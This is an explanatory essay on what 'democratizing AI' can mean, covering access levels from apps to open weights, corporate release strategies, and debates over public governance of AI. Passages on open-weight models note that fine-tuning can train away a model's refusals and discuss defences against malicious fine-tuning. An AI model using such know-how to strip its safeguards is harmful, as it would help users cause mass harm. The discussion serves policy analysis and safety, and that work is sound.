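# "Democratizing AI": what it could mean, and whether access to powerful AI should be widened or restricted

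## What access to an AI system consists of

To "democratize" artificial intelligence can mean giving more people access to it or giving more people a say over it. In April 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, placed "democratization" first among its principles, and *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) explained the word in both senses. In November, the company released GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest hacking model at that date, to only a handful of approved customers because it feared what attackers would do with it, as Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. Is that restriction consistent with the company's commitment to democratization?

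An AI model is a program that has learned from examples. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers (hundreds of billions of them in a large model) that determine how it turns a request into an answer. A developer can let outsiders send requests to a model while keeping the weights private, or it can publish the weights for anyone to copy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose every component is public.

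### From using an app to training a model

Most people meet AI through an app. The user types a request, the developer's computers run the model, and an answer comes back. The user can do only what the app allows. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this hosted access to consumer software that runs in the cloud. Because every request passes through the developer's computers, the developer has a good deal of control. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor use, cap the number of requests, spot odd behavior, investigate abuse, cut a user off, improve the safeguards, or retire the model.

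Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, and that training is part of the weights, so it goes with them when they are released. The developer can also run filters and monitoring, which stay on its own servers. App users find it hard to tell the two apart, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) warns that hidden filters can skew a user's idea of what the model itself can do. OpenAI made the separation visible in August 2026, when it gave general users its GPT-5.6 Sol model with an extra screen on cybersecurity requests and gave approved defenders the same model without the screen, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Even without the screen, the model refused some requests because of its training.

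A business can build a model into its own product through an application programming interface, or API, which lets its software send requests to the model automatically. The business can write standing instructions for the model, connect it to company records and sell the result. Its customers use the product, but the developer still runs the model and handles every request, and the product loses its model if the developer revokes access. The developer usually charges the business by volume. Solaiman and colleagues found that in early 2025 Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $15 per million tokens the model produced.

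Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples so that its weights shift toward a particular job, such as drafting contracts. The customer supplies the examples, and the developer trains the model on its own machines, keeps the weights, and gives the customer access to the adapted model through the API. The developer can check the examples beforehand and switch off the adapted model afterward, as it can the original. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing than training from scratch, which also makes it easier to train a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

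The next level of access is the open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, such as Meta's Llama 4 or the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. People often call these models "open source", but Bengio and colleagues point out that most are released without the data and code used to train them, and that Llama's license is too restrictive for the label. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on private documents without sending them to anybody, keep the same version for as long as they like, fine-tune it without asking, and pass copies on. The developer sees none of this, and none of the controls listed in the MAIAM paper work on that copy.

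Open-weight models have "no undo button", as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, can take a file down. That will stop many casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can post it elsewhere. A host that runs a model for its users can fix a flaw for all of them at once, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model can only release a better version and hope people switch. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) add in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that users who mean to exploit the flaw have good reason to keep the old version.

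Some safeguards also survive downloading better than others. The developer can't supervise how a downloaded model is used, and a user can train away its refusals with harmful examples. Developers can make that harder by removing dangerous material from the training data, which leaves less dangerous knowledge for later training to bring out. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this worked ten times better against malicious fine-tuning than defenses added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities.

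*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) tells evaluators to measure what a well-resourced user could get an open-weight model to do by fine-tuning it, which may be much more than the released version will do. OpenAI tried something like this with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it published in August 2025. It fine-tuned them for harmful purposes and reported that they stayed below its "high" capability threshold. Few developers do the same, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

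Weights can also spread further than the developer intended. To prevent misuse, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to academic researchers and others case by case. A week later, somebody had leaked them onto a file-sharing network, as Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) recount in *Democratising AI*.

Anyone who has a model's weights also needs hardware that can run them. Solaiman and colleagues examined the case of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. The weights alone take up 405 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, or 810 at the original two bytes. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI companies use, holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000 in early 2025. The one-byte version needs at least eight of these chips, which cost $200,000. The two-byte version needs eleven, or twelve to handle the longest inputs, which brings the cost to about $300,000 before servers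 and electricity. Users can avoid the upfront cost by renting machines from a cloud company or choosing a smaller model. DeepSeek, for example, has published an 8-billion-weight version of R1 that runs on a personal computer, which it made by distillation, or training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Access can also mean being able to make a model, not only run somebody else's. That takes data, algorithms and computing power, which *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) calls the "AI triad". An outsider with all three can check what a model learned from, change the mix of data, and train a different model without anyone's permission. Some developers have published their data and code. BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, came out of a project with more than 1,000 volunteers, and its weights, data and code are all available under a license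 that limits some uses. The data need not be a great obstacle. The Pile, a public training set, takes up 1,346 gigabytes and fits on a single ordinary hard drive. Code can be a bigger obstacle, because it won't run if it depends on in-house software that the developer has kept back.

Computing power, unlike data and code, cannot be downloaded. The owner of a data center can refuse to rent it out, whereas a developer cannot take back data and code it has published. The leading models also cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, Bengio and colleagues report. It is uncertain how long cost will remain a barrier. Kembery cites a projection from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the price of training a model to a given level of ability would fall about a thousandfold in five years if current trends held.

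### What a model can do, and how much it helps

How much access matters depends on what the model can do. Many of its abilities are dual-use, meaning they can be used for good or harm. Seger and colleagues give the example of AI tools for discovering drugs, which chemists can easily use to find new poisons. Dual-use abilities are also common in computer security. A tester may try to break into a server to find out whether it is safe, and Shao notes that criminals use the same methods. A filter that blocks requests for help with these methods will hinder both testers and criminals.

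Most dual-use abilities could do only limited damage. Dangerous capabilities are those that could help a user cause mass harm, chiefly through cyberattacks or through biological and chemical weapons. In 2023, Seger and colleagues thought that existing models arguably fell short of the level needed for the most extreme risks. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its own scale, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

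A model that can explain something dangerous may still add little to what a person could find out anyway. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much a tool improves someone's ability to do something, compared with what they could do without it. Satellite navigation gives a lot of uplift to a visitor driving through an unfamiliar city, but hardly any to an experienced local taxi driver. In an uplift study, researchers set people a task, give some of them the model and the others a baseline such as ordinary internet access, and compare the results. Uplift depends on the person as well as the model, so a study of novices doesn't measure how much the same model would help a trained virologist.

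Developers sometimes have to act before they know whether a model is dangerous. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues.

### Who, which capability, and on what terms

A decision about access therefore has three parts: who gets it, which capability they get, and on what terms. IBTimes Australia reported that GPT-6 Cyber helps approved security teams find and exploit software flaws, while OpenAI monitors their use and by default accepts API requests only from approved networks. Changing any one part would make it a different decision, such as giving the same teams a weaker model or letting them download the same one.

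The labels "open" and "closed" leave out all of this, including who can use a model. "Closed" covers both a research model that never leaves the laboratory and a free app that anyone with a phone can use. An "open" model that needs $200,000 worth of chips may well reach fewer people directly than a "closed" one with a good app. Some downloads are also restricted. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes how developers on Hugging Face can require users to share a username and email address, or agree to particular terms, before downloading a model.

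The labels also don't distinguish models by capability. A small program that sorts photographs and a model close to the best in the world are both "open-weight" if their weights are publicly available. *Beyond the Binary* tries to separate advanced models from the rest using size as a rough guide, but acknowledges that size is no longer a perfect measure of a model's capabilities or risk.

The level of access matters most for the terms, because it determines which conditions a developer can enforce and which it can later revise. A host can begin with a few users, add more, and reduce access again if it chooses. On December 1, less than a month after launching GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI announced that eligible customers of Amazon's cloud service could also get it through the same program for approved users. OpenAI could still remove any of them. A developer that publishes a model's weights has to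 settle the terms beforehand. Its license may forbid certain uses, but it can't see what people do with their copies, and it can later widen access but not narrow it.

OpenAI can offer a general model to everyone and a hacking model to a few without contradicting itself on access, because these are separate decisions about different capabilities. OpenAI also states in its first principle that AI companies should not make the key decisions alone, and it approves the customers for GPT-6 Cyber itself. Whether that counts as democratization depends on which meaning of the word is used.

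## Wider use, broken monopolies and marketing

When people spoke of "democratizing" 3D printers in the early 2010s, they meant that the public could now buy, build and operate them. They were not calling for democratic control over what was printed. Seger and colleagues give this example in *Democratising AI* and find that people in AI mostly use the word in the same way, to mean that more people can access the technology or help build it. Speakers have differed a good deal on what people would get access to.

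### What each speaker promised

Microsoft took up the phrase in September 2016, saying in *Democratizing AI* that it would take AI "from the ivory towers and make it accessible for all". It promised better digital assistants, AI features in every application, the same features for outside developers to build into their own software, and computing power from Azure, its cloud service. It compared all this to the printing press. The comparison is loose, because a printer in 1500 could own a press, while Microsoft's customers would rent computing power from the company.

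Fortune (2016) treated "democratizing A.I." as a way for Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to position the company. The big technology firms were then hiring AI researchers so fast that analysts wondered whether they were hoarding talent. That November, Microsoft's *Advancing our ambition to democratize artificial intelligence* (2016) combined the slogan with a sales pitch. It announced a partnership with OpenAI, then a nonprofit, which had chosen Azure as its main cloud, and introduced a service for running chatbots on Azure, with customers paying only for the computing their bots used. This was good business for Microsoft, but it also widened access, because small firms that could never have bought a data center could now rent time on one.

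In May 2022, Meta offered fuller access to a large language model, though to far fewer people. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) said that the public could sometimes use such models through paid APIs, but only a few rich laboratories could study them fully. Meta therefore let outside researchers have OPT-175B, which has 175 billion weights. They had to apply, and the license ruled out commercial use, as SiliconANGLE (2022) reported. By late July, more than 4,500 people and institutions had asked for the model, and Meta had approved 668 organizations in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry laboratories, according to Meta (2022).

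In 2022 Stability AI, a British start-up, released Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. Anyone who accepted the company's terms could download and change the model without applying for access, and it could run on a home computer's graphics card. Emad Mostaque, then the chief executive, argued that people needed to build the technology for themselves because nobody knew better than the Vietnamese what was best for Vietnam. Microsoft had offered people a service and Meta had given researchers a model to study, while Stability AI let people make different products from its model, including ones the company might not like.

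In its principles of April 2026, OpenAI makes the largest promise of all and keeps the most freedom to depart from it. Altman aims to bring "truly general AI" to as many people as possible, in easy-to-use systems with plenty of computing power. He also wants the resulting prosperity shared, but leaves much of that work to governments, which "may need to consider new economic models". He calls for democratic decisions about AI without naming a process for making them. In the last of the five principles, OpenAI reserves the right to change the others. Altman says the company may at times have to trade some of its users' empowerment for society's resilience, and he promises to say so when it does. None of the principles commits OpenAI to publishing its models' weights.

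Governments had adopted this language two months earlier, at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where "democratizing AI resources" was one of seven themes. The declaration that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published afterward refers to a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The intended beneficiaries are countries more than individuals. The declaration presents affordable connectivity, digital infrastructure and access to AI resources as ways for every country to develop and use AI for its own citizens. Ninety countries, the European Union and a United Nations fund for farming endorsed it. The countries include the United States, China, Switzerland and Iran, so "democratic" can hardly refer to how a country chooses its government.

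The declaration's endorsement of the charter commits its signatories to very little. It describes the charter as "voluntary and non-binding", and the signatories "take note" of it, wording diplomats use to avoid adopting a text. The declaration sets no sum of money, number of chips or deadline. Meta's 2022 offer was far narrower, but it did give a model to 668 organizations.

### Use, development and profits

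Seger and colleagues sort promises to democratize AI into four kinds: those about its use, development, profits and governance. Democratizing governance means giving the affected public influence over decisions about AI. The other three kinds are about access to AI tools, to the work of making them, or to the money they bring in.

The main aim of democratizing use is to spread the benefits of AI. Some of these are small pleasures, such as a poem on request, but others matter more to people with fewer resources. A chatbot can give medical information to people who live far from a doctor or can't afford one, and it can help a person with little schooling write a formal complaint that an official will take seriously. Developers also benefit from having many users, who will do things with a product that no internal tester would have thought of. Lower prices, simpler interfaces and help for organizations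 that want to fit AI into their work can all widen use, as can a decent internet connection in some regions.

However, an AI tool can benefit many people even if few use it. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from running a drug-discovery tool that can also find poisons. A small group could run it under controls while everyone who needed the resulting medicines got them. Seger and colleagues would count the medicines as "democratized" even though the tool wasn't. A company that measures how much good it does by its number of users overlooks cases like this.

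Democratizing development means letting more people help design and build AI. One hope is that this would speed up development. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, has said that technology companies' employees can't imagine all the valuable things that could be done with AI, so hundreds of millions of others should be able to build with it. Another hope is that AI products would suit more people. A small group of similar developers tends to make products that work worse for people unlike themselves, and Mostaque's remark about Vietnam expressed a version of this worry. Outsiders may also find flaws that a company's staff have missed.

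Publishing a model is only one way to involve these people. A government or company can also grant time on a computer cluster, pay for training courses, or provide tools that let people build a model without writing code. Somebody may also have to organize the work. When a thousand or so volunteers built a new model, BLOOM, the start-up Hugging Face coordinated them and the French government provided money.

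Faster progress is also the most doubtful of these hopes. Seger and colleagues point out that the public may not want it if laws and safety measures can't keep up with AI.

Profits are a separate matter, since a billion people could use AI every day while nearly all the money went to the shareholders of five companies. Scott, whose employer has its headquarters on the West Coast of the United States, said in 2021 that it would be a failure if most of the value went to a handful of firms there. People who want to spread the money more evenly hope to keep poorer countries from falling further behind, support workers whose jobs AI takes over, and pay the writers and artists whose work went into the training data.

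Philanthropy is one way to share AI profits, but donors can change their minds. Taxes are steadier, and a government could use them to pay every citizen a basic income. However, Seger and colleagues report a concern that taxation might be inadequate if one or two laboratories made enormous monopoly profits. The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed in 2020, is meant for that case. A company that chose to sign it would be bound to donate a meaningful part of its profits if they exceeded a set share of the world's economic output, such as 1 percent, in a later year. A body called the Distributor would pass the money on to charities, infrastructure projects or governments.

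That threshold is very high. The world produces more than $100 trillion in goods and services a year, so 1 percent is over $1 trillion in profit. Meta took in $59.36 billion from advertising in a recent quarter, according to PPC Land, a trade publication. Four such quarters would bring in about $237 billion before costs, less than a quarter of the threshold. A company can therefore sign the clause today at almost no expense. This makes signatures easier to get, but the clause would do nothing about large AI profits that fall below the threshold.

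Seger and colleagues conclude that anyone who only means "make available to everyone" should say something like "broad accessibility" instead of "democratization". The advice is sensible, but companies have little reason to follow it.

### Breaking a monopoly

Many people who call for democratizing AI want to stop a few companies from controlling the supply, a goal the fourfold division doesn't list separately. Seger and colleagues mention monopoly as a worry about both development and profits, but it deserves its own heading, because a company could do a great deal to democratize use while monopolizing the supply. If everyone on Earth used the same excellent, free chatbot because there was no other, use would be fully democratized, but the owner could change the terms at any time and users would have nothing to switch to.

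Democratizing AI in the anti-monopoly sense depends on whether people can leave a provider. Open-weight models make this easier because several companies can offer the same model. On October 15, 2026, Meta published the weights of a large model for programming and other long tasks, and its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) named seven companies already selling hosted access to it. If one of them raises its price or drops a feature, a customer can get the same model from another, whereas a customer leaving a closed model has to switch models and find out what no longer works.

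The license limits this competition. Any business with more than $20 million in revenue over the past twelve months, counting its affiliates, must sign a separate agreement with Meta before it sells access to Muse Spark Open, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Small firms can host the model freely, but the firms big enough to push prices down for everybody need Meta's permission. DeepSeek's model licenses, by contrast, have no revenue ceiling.

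A competitor needs more than a free model, even one with the most generous license. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued this in *Nature* in 2024. They examined the models, data, labor, software tools and computing power behind "open" AI, and concluded that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in the industry. People can inspect, reuse and build on an open model, but mostly with resources that large companies own. Muse Spark Open is an example of this dependence in chips, cloud services, data and distribution.

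The cost of chips has shrunk more than any other obstacle, at least for a single user. The model has 816 billion weights, about twice as many as the Llama model that needed at least $200,000 worth of Nvidia chips in early 2025. But it uses only 42 billion of them at a time, so a slower machine can run it at a usable speed if it has about a terabyte of memory to hold the rest. Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) put the price of four suitable Apple desktop computers at roughly $38,000, which a small company could afford but most households could not. Serving thousands of customers at once is harder. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* notes that running open models at scale can take a lot of computing power and expertise. Meta has tuned the model for chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia, so buyers have a choice of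 suppliers, but releasing a free model doesn't increase the number of chipmakers.

Most businesses will rent machines instead of buying them, which benefits the big cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered the weights on their platforms from the day of release. If a customer runs the model there, the cloud company earns rent on the machines, just as it would with a different model. Price competition among models may even benefit the cloud companies.

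Publishing the weights also doesn't hand over the training data or the new data that keeps coming in from users. That user data is worth money to Meta. Vercel, a company that sells developers access to many AI models, lists a version of the hosted Muse Spark 1.2 at a much lower rate for customers who let Meta train on their inputs and the model's outputs. A competitor who downloads the weights gets what Meta's model had learned by October, while Meta keeps collecting new data.

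Established companies also have an advantage in reaching users. Meta is building an assistant into Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and its smart glasses. A start-up could put the same model into its own app, but would still have to persuade every user to install it. Microsoft had this advantage in 2016 when it promised to put AI into Office. Reach is probably the hardest of these advantages for outsiders to copy, because published code doesn't give them an existing customer base.

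Open weights weaken the market power that comes from being the only company with a good model. That is worthwhile, but a company can still be dominant in something else.

### Why a company gives a model away

Models cost a great deal to train, and a company that gives one away lets its rivals copy it, adapt it and sell it cheaply. Fortune (2025) gives this as the reason most leading laboratories keep theirs private. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2024 that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, because the company didn't depend on selling access to models. Meta sells advertising, so a good model is an input to its business, and a firm generally benefits when its inputs get cheaper, particularly if its competitors make their money by selling them.

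*Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, applies the same reasoning to prices. Meta, like Google, can subsidize its models with advertising revenue, while other laboratories depend on subscriptions and API fees. Zuckerberg has called those laboratories' prices "very extreme". He may be right, and customers will benefit from lower prices. But lower prices may hurt rivals without an advertising business, and if enough of those rivals gave up, customers would have fewer providers to choose from.

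Muse Glimmer shows several of these motives at once. Meta had turned away from open weights when it introduced Muse Spark as a closed model, which *Life After Llama* describes as a pivot. On August 10, 2026, it partly reversed that change by releasing Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights distilled from the much larger Muse Spark, which remained closed. By storing each weight less precisely, Meta cut the memory Glimmer needs from more than 55 gigabytes to less than 20, so it runs on a home computer with one good graphics card, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026). Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommended it for private documents and personal assistants, where people may not want to send their data to anyone.

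Meta could give Glimmer away without giving away its best product. Developers who liked the small model might go on to pay for the large one. They would also be learning Meta's tools and building products that worked with its models. Such use of Llama had already given Meta influence over how others built AI, even while rivals earned more by selling access, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. Nolan also suggests reasons that have less to do with technology: Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, its investors wanted reassurance, and it could ask Washington to support American open models.

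On the same day, Zuckerberg published Meta's 6,500-word letter *The Future is for Everyone*, which argues that the safest course is to distribute very powerful AI widely. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the letter and none of "advertising".

### When a self-interested promise is true

A commercial motive does not make the promise false, but the promise has to be checked directly. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that has campaigned against Meta's whole business model, called the letter self-serving but said that it "unfortunately" had to agree with Zuckerberg about open-source AI. But Matt Lane, its senior policy counsel, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that if everyone ended up using AI that Meta had designed, only Meta would benefit, even if every model were fully open. He wanted support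 for open AI from beyond the big companies, and as much competition as possible.

In August, Meta said it would soon publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. It kept that promise 66 days later by releasing Muse Spark Open, which had additional safety training. People who had assumed they would get only Glimmer were wrong.

But the terms had changed. Glimmer has a standard Apache 2.0 license, which lets anybody use the model commercially, while the license for Muse Spark Open has the $20 million threshold. The argument Zuckerberg made about Llama in 2024 no longer quite holds, because Meta now sells API access to the Muse Spark models, and a large company that hosted Muse Spark Open at a low price could take paying customers away. Such a company was unlikely to build a business on Glimmer that would worry Meta. Meta gave the more generous license to the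 model that could do it less harm, as you would expect if it was acting in its own interest.

So a company's motive is a fairly good guide to how long its promise will last. Meta published Llama when openness suited it, closed Muse Spark when openness no longer seemed to, and opened it again when the situation changed. The situation may change again. In August, Meta was preparing a stronger model, internally named Watermelon, and it was unclear whether outsiders would ever get the weights. Meta's statement that it wants "everyone to have access to the best models" may therefore not be a safe basis for planning.

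This matters much less for what a company has already handed over. Someone who downloaded Glimmer in August can go on using it under the same license whatever Zuckerberg decides next year, but a free chatbot lasts only as long as the company chooses to provide it. The letter promises free versions of Meta's AI for billions of people, plus an auction where people can bid for more computing power. Meta says the auction will give everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people collectively value most. But an auction measures value by what people pay, and a hedge fund can pay more than a school. PPC Land notes that the letter discusses a world where one person has powerful AI and a world where everyone does, but not one where everyone has some and a few have far more.

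### Three ways to widen access, scored

Suppose a government has money to spend on "democratizing AI" and is considering three proposals. It could pay a private company to run a free chatbot for all its citizens on the company's servers. It could pay the company to publish a model like Muse Spark Open under the same license. Or it could give universities and small firms free time on a publicly owned computer cluster to train their own models.

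The scores below run from 0 (little or no change) to 3 (a large change). "Use" is how many more people can use a capable model without much money or skill. "Development" is how far outsiders can study, alter and build models. "Profits" is how much of the money from AI reaches people outside the leading companies. "Market power" is how much easier it becomes to do without any one company. The scores are rough judgments, and another person could reasonably change several of them by a point.

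| | Use | Development | Profits | Market power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open-weight model | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Public computing grant | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The chatbot does by far the best on use, since anyone with a phone can start using it the same day. But its users can't see inside the model or change it, and the public money goes to the company that runs it. Its score of 0 for market power may be too high, because a free, publicly funded service from one supplier would make it harder for all the others to compete.

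The open-weight model scores in every column but doesn't come first in two of them. Few citizens own $38,000 worth of computers, so most would have to wait for somebody to build an app. Developers can adapt the model but can't redo the original training. The model gets a point for profits because a small firm can build a product on it and keep the earnings without paying Meta a fee for every request, though nobody gets a share of Meta's own profits. Customers can move between hosts, but the model gets two points rather than three for market power because of the limit on large hosts.

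The computing grant gets the top score for development because recipients can choose their own data and train a model that no company would have made. There would be few recipients, though, so someone who cared more about the number of developers than about how much each could do might well put the open-weight model first. The grant could eventually produce new competitors, but they would still need chips from the usual manufacturers and a way to reach customers. Most citizens would notice no change, at least until a recipient made something they could use.

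The grant's terms can change these scores. If the government required recipients to publish their models, as the makers of BLOOM did, the grant would gain some of the open-weight model's advantages. Profits would barely change, because none of the three proposals affects what the leading companies earn. The government would need a tax for that, or a version of the Windfall Clause with a much lower threshold.

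Adding up each row gives the open-weight model 6 points, the grant 4 and the chatbot 3. These totals count market power and use equally, but a person with a phone and no doctor nearby may think use matters more. If use counts three times as much as each of the other columns, the chatbot wins with 9 points to the open-weight model's 8, and the grant still has 4. Somebody has to decide how much each column should count, and a company can make its model available to everyone without letting them take part in that decision.

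## Democratizing AI as collective decision-making

On a stricter view, only letting people take part in that decision deserves to be called "democratizing AI". *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?* (Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues) defends this view with the example of the Gilbert U-238 Atomic Energy Lab, a 1950s children's kit for measuring the radioactivity of real uranium. The kit widened access to uranium, but few parents today would want it back in the shops. More recently, 3D printers have let anyone with the right materials make a plastic gun. Wide access can be good or bad depending on the thing, so access alone can't be what makes democracy worth having.

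### Does wide access count as democratic?

The argument has four premises. First, democracy is valuable because it gives people a free, fair and equal way to decide matters of public concern together. Second, who gets powerful AI is a matter of public concern, since one person's use of a model can harm or help people who never use it. Third, a fair procedure can lead to a decision to restrict access or to widen it. Fourth, people who call a policy "democratic" are crediting it with the value that democracy has. If all this is right, widening access isn't enough to make a policy democratic, and a policy that restricts access can be democratic if the public has fairly chosen it.

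Seger and colleagues also give the governance sense priority when it conflicts with the others. They cite legal limits on some medicines, treaties on nuclear weapons and rules for hazardous laboratories as restrictions that a public may well want. In their view, a democratic process has to produce legitimacy, meaning that people accept the process as fair and well considered even if they would have chosen differently.

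Neither Stability AI's decision to widen access nor OpenAI's decision to restrict it democratized AI in the governance sense, because each company made the decision itself. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI warned against having "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world", but his company was also unelected when it decided to give everyone Stable Diffusion. OpenAI likewise decided on its own to limit GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers.

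The easiest premise to attack is the one about why democracy is valuable, because people may want it to prevent any group from having too much power over the rest, as well as to provide a fair procedure. If AI becomes a main source of power in society, spreading it could make people more equal, however the release came about. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, for whom people are dominated when others set the conditions of their actions and they have no comparable influence in return. Someone who runs a downloaded model escapes one such relationship, because the developer can no longer change the terms. But the download gives them no influence over a bank whose own model rejects their loan application, or over a stranger who uses another copy to write malware. Wielinga and Buijsman therefore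 argue that people should have a say in how AI systems are governed, which a private copy doesn't provide.

A better defense of wide access is that self-rule depends on it. Suppose a majority voted to close every newspaper. The vote might be fair, but the next one would be less fair because voters would know less. AI could become important in the same way if people came to need it to understand a long bill or challenge an official's decision. A majority would then have no more right to take AI away from a minority than to take away their votes. Seger and colleagues leave room for this argument, since they include constitutional protections for individuals and minorities among democratic processes.

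This would probably justify access to a good general chatbot and perhaps the freedom to study how such models work. It is hard to see why voters would need dangerous capabilities, such as help making a nerve agent. So the claim that only collective governance counts as democratic is too strong for ordinary AI, but it holds up well for dangerous capabilities.

Collective decisions also have limits. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley criticizes "homogenizing democracy", the attempt to find out what the good majority believes about life and then push everyone else into going along. Masley contrasts it with norms that stop Christians from forcing non-Christians to attend church. Masley's criticism is a good reason not to hold a vote on what a chatbot should tell people about God. It is a weaker argument against collectively deciding whether to release a tool that could injure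 bystanders, because leaving that choice to each individual also imposes risks on other people.

In *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, Ting-An Lin, a philosopher who co-wrote the uranium essay, argues that people can keep applying "democratizing AI" to use and development as well as governance, provided they make clear which they mean, because all three can change who has power over whom. Lin warns of "democracy washing", in which the label sounds so admirable that nobody examines what a company is doing under it. Seger and colleagues would instead prevent this by reserving the word for governance.

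### Why ask the public?

One reason to involve the public is that people disagree about right and wrong. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that they also disagree about how to settle such disagreements, so nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction which values an AI system should follow. Whoever chooses those values anyway may be exercising authority over others without a right to it. A fair collective decision could help justify that authority, though perhaps not fully, since a majority vote for a limit on AI will not give someone who rejects majority rule a reason to accept it.

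People may also care about being heard, whatever the result. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. Explaining how the algorithm worked didn't make participants think it was fairer, but letting them try out and discuss other divisions did, even though 80 percent of the groups made no changes. They may have valued the chance to speak, or found that no other division was better. A company might want to exploit this result, since it suggests that consultation can make people more content with a decision that stays the same.

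Another concern is leaving a dangerous decision to one company. Seger and colleagues attribute the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill largely to cost-cutting by BP, and suggest that competition could push AI developers into similar mistakes. Acosta-Navas and colleagues think that democratic governance is particularly good at avoiding very bad outcomes. This may well be true of famines and wars, but democratic governance of AI has too short a track record to judge.

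### Five objections to broader participation

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls for more people to be more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He makes five objections, the first of which is that AI doesn't need this kind of legitimation.

Participation takes time and money, so it needs a justification. In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) explain that Himmelreich considers three possible justifications: coercion, pervasive effects on people's lives, and involvement in a shared system of cooperation. Himmelreich argues that AI adds none of these to what was already there. For example, a court that uses sentencing software was coercive before it had the software. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI does coerce people in a broader sense, because hospitals, banks and courts have adopted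 it so widely that nobody can opt out. But this sense is so broad that it would also cover electricity, which people can't easily opt out of either.

Wielinga and Buijsman have a stronger reply about pervasive effects. Himmelreich attributes these effects to the institutions that use AI, but social networks and search engines could not have their present influence without their algorithms. Dangerous capabilities are a clearer example. If a company releases a model that helps criminals attack hospital computers, patients bear the risk even if they have never used AI.

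Himmelreich's second objection is that more participation would be redundant because it overlaps with existing governance. Noorman and Swierstra, in *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective*, think relying on existing institutions is too limited, since AI already influences the democratic processes meant to control it. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a more ordinary gap in Dutch municipalities, where civil servants have introduced algorithms on their own authority, so citizens had no say, even through the politicians they elected. An elected council could fix this by voting on each system. That would need no new assembly, and Himmelreich would have little reason to object.

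The third objection is that the people with most to lose from a bad AI system often have the least time, money and freedom to organize, so an open consultation may mainly amplify the views of people who were already comfortable. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants, and Maas and Moreno Inglés would involve representative groups instead of everybody. Both measures help, but a company could still use a paid panel to make its product easier to sell to the groups the panel represents. Maas and Moreno Inglés therefore want participants to be able to refuse a system altogether, an option that such exercises often leave out.

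Himmelreich also calls participation "morally myopic", meaning that it creates oversights and moral problems of its own. An essay from Publix, a journalism center in Berlin, lists similar doubts that its author kept hearing: democracies can fall for misinformation, move slowly and then suddenly change course, and ignore experts when polarized. Companies have faults too, as BP's record shows, so the fair comparison is between two imperfect decision-makers. Lin adds that groups whose members think differently tend to notice more of the risks in a complicated problem. But those differences wouldn't let them judge whether a model could help somebody make a virus, because that judgment takes laboratory expertise. Experts can estimate the risk, and the public can then decide how much of it to accept.

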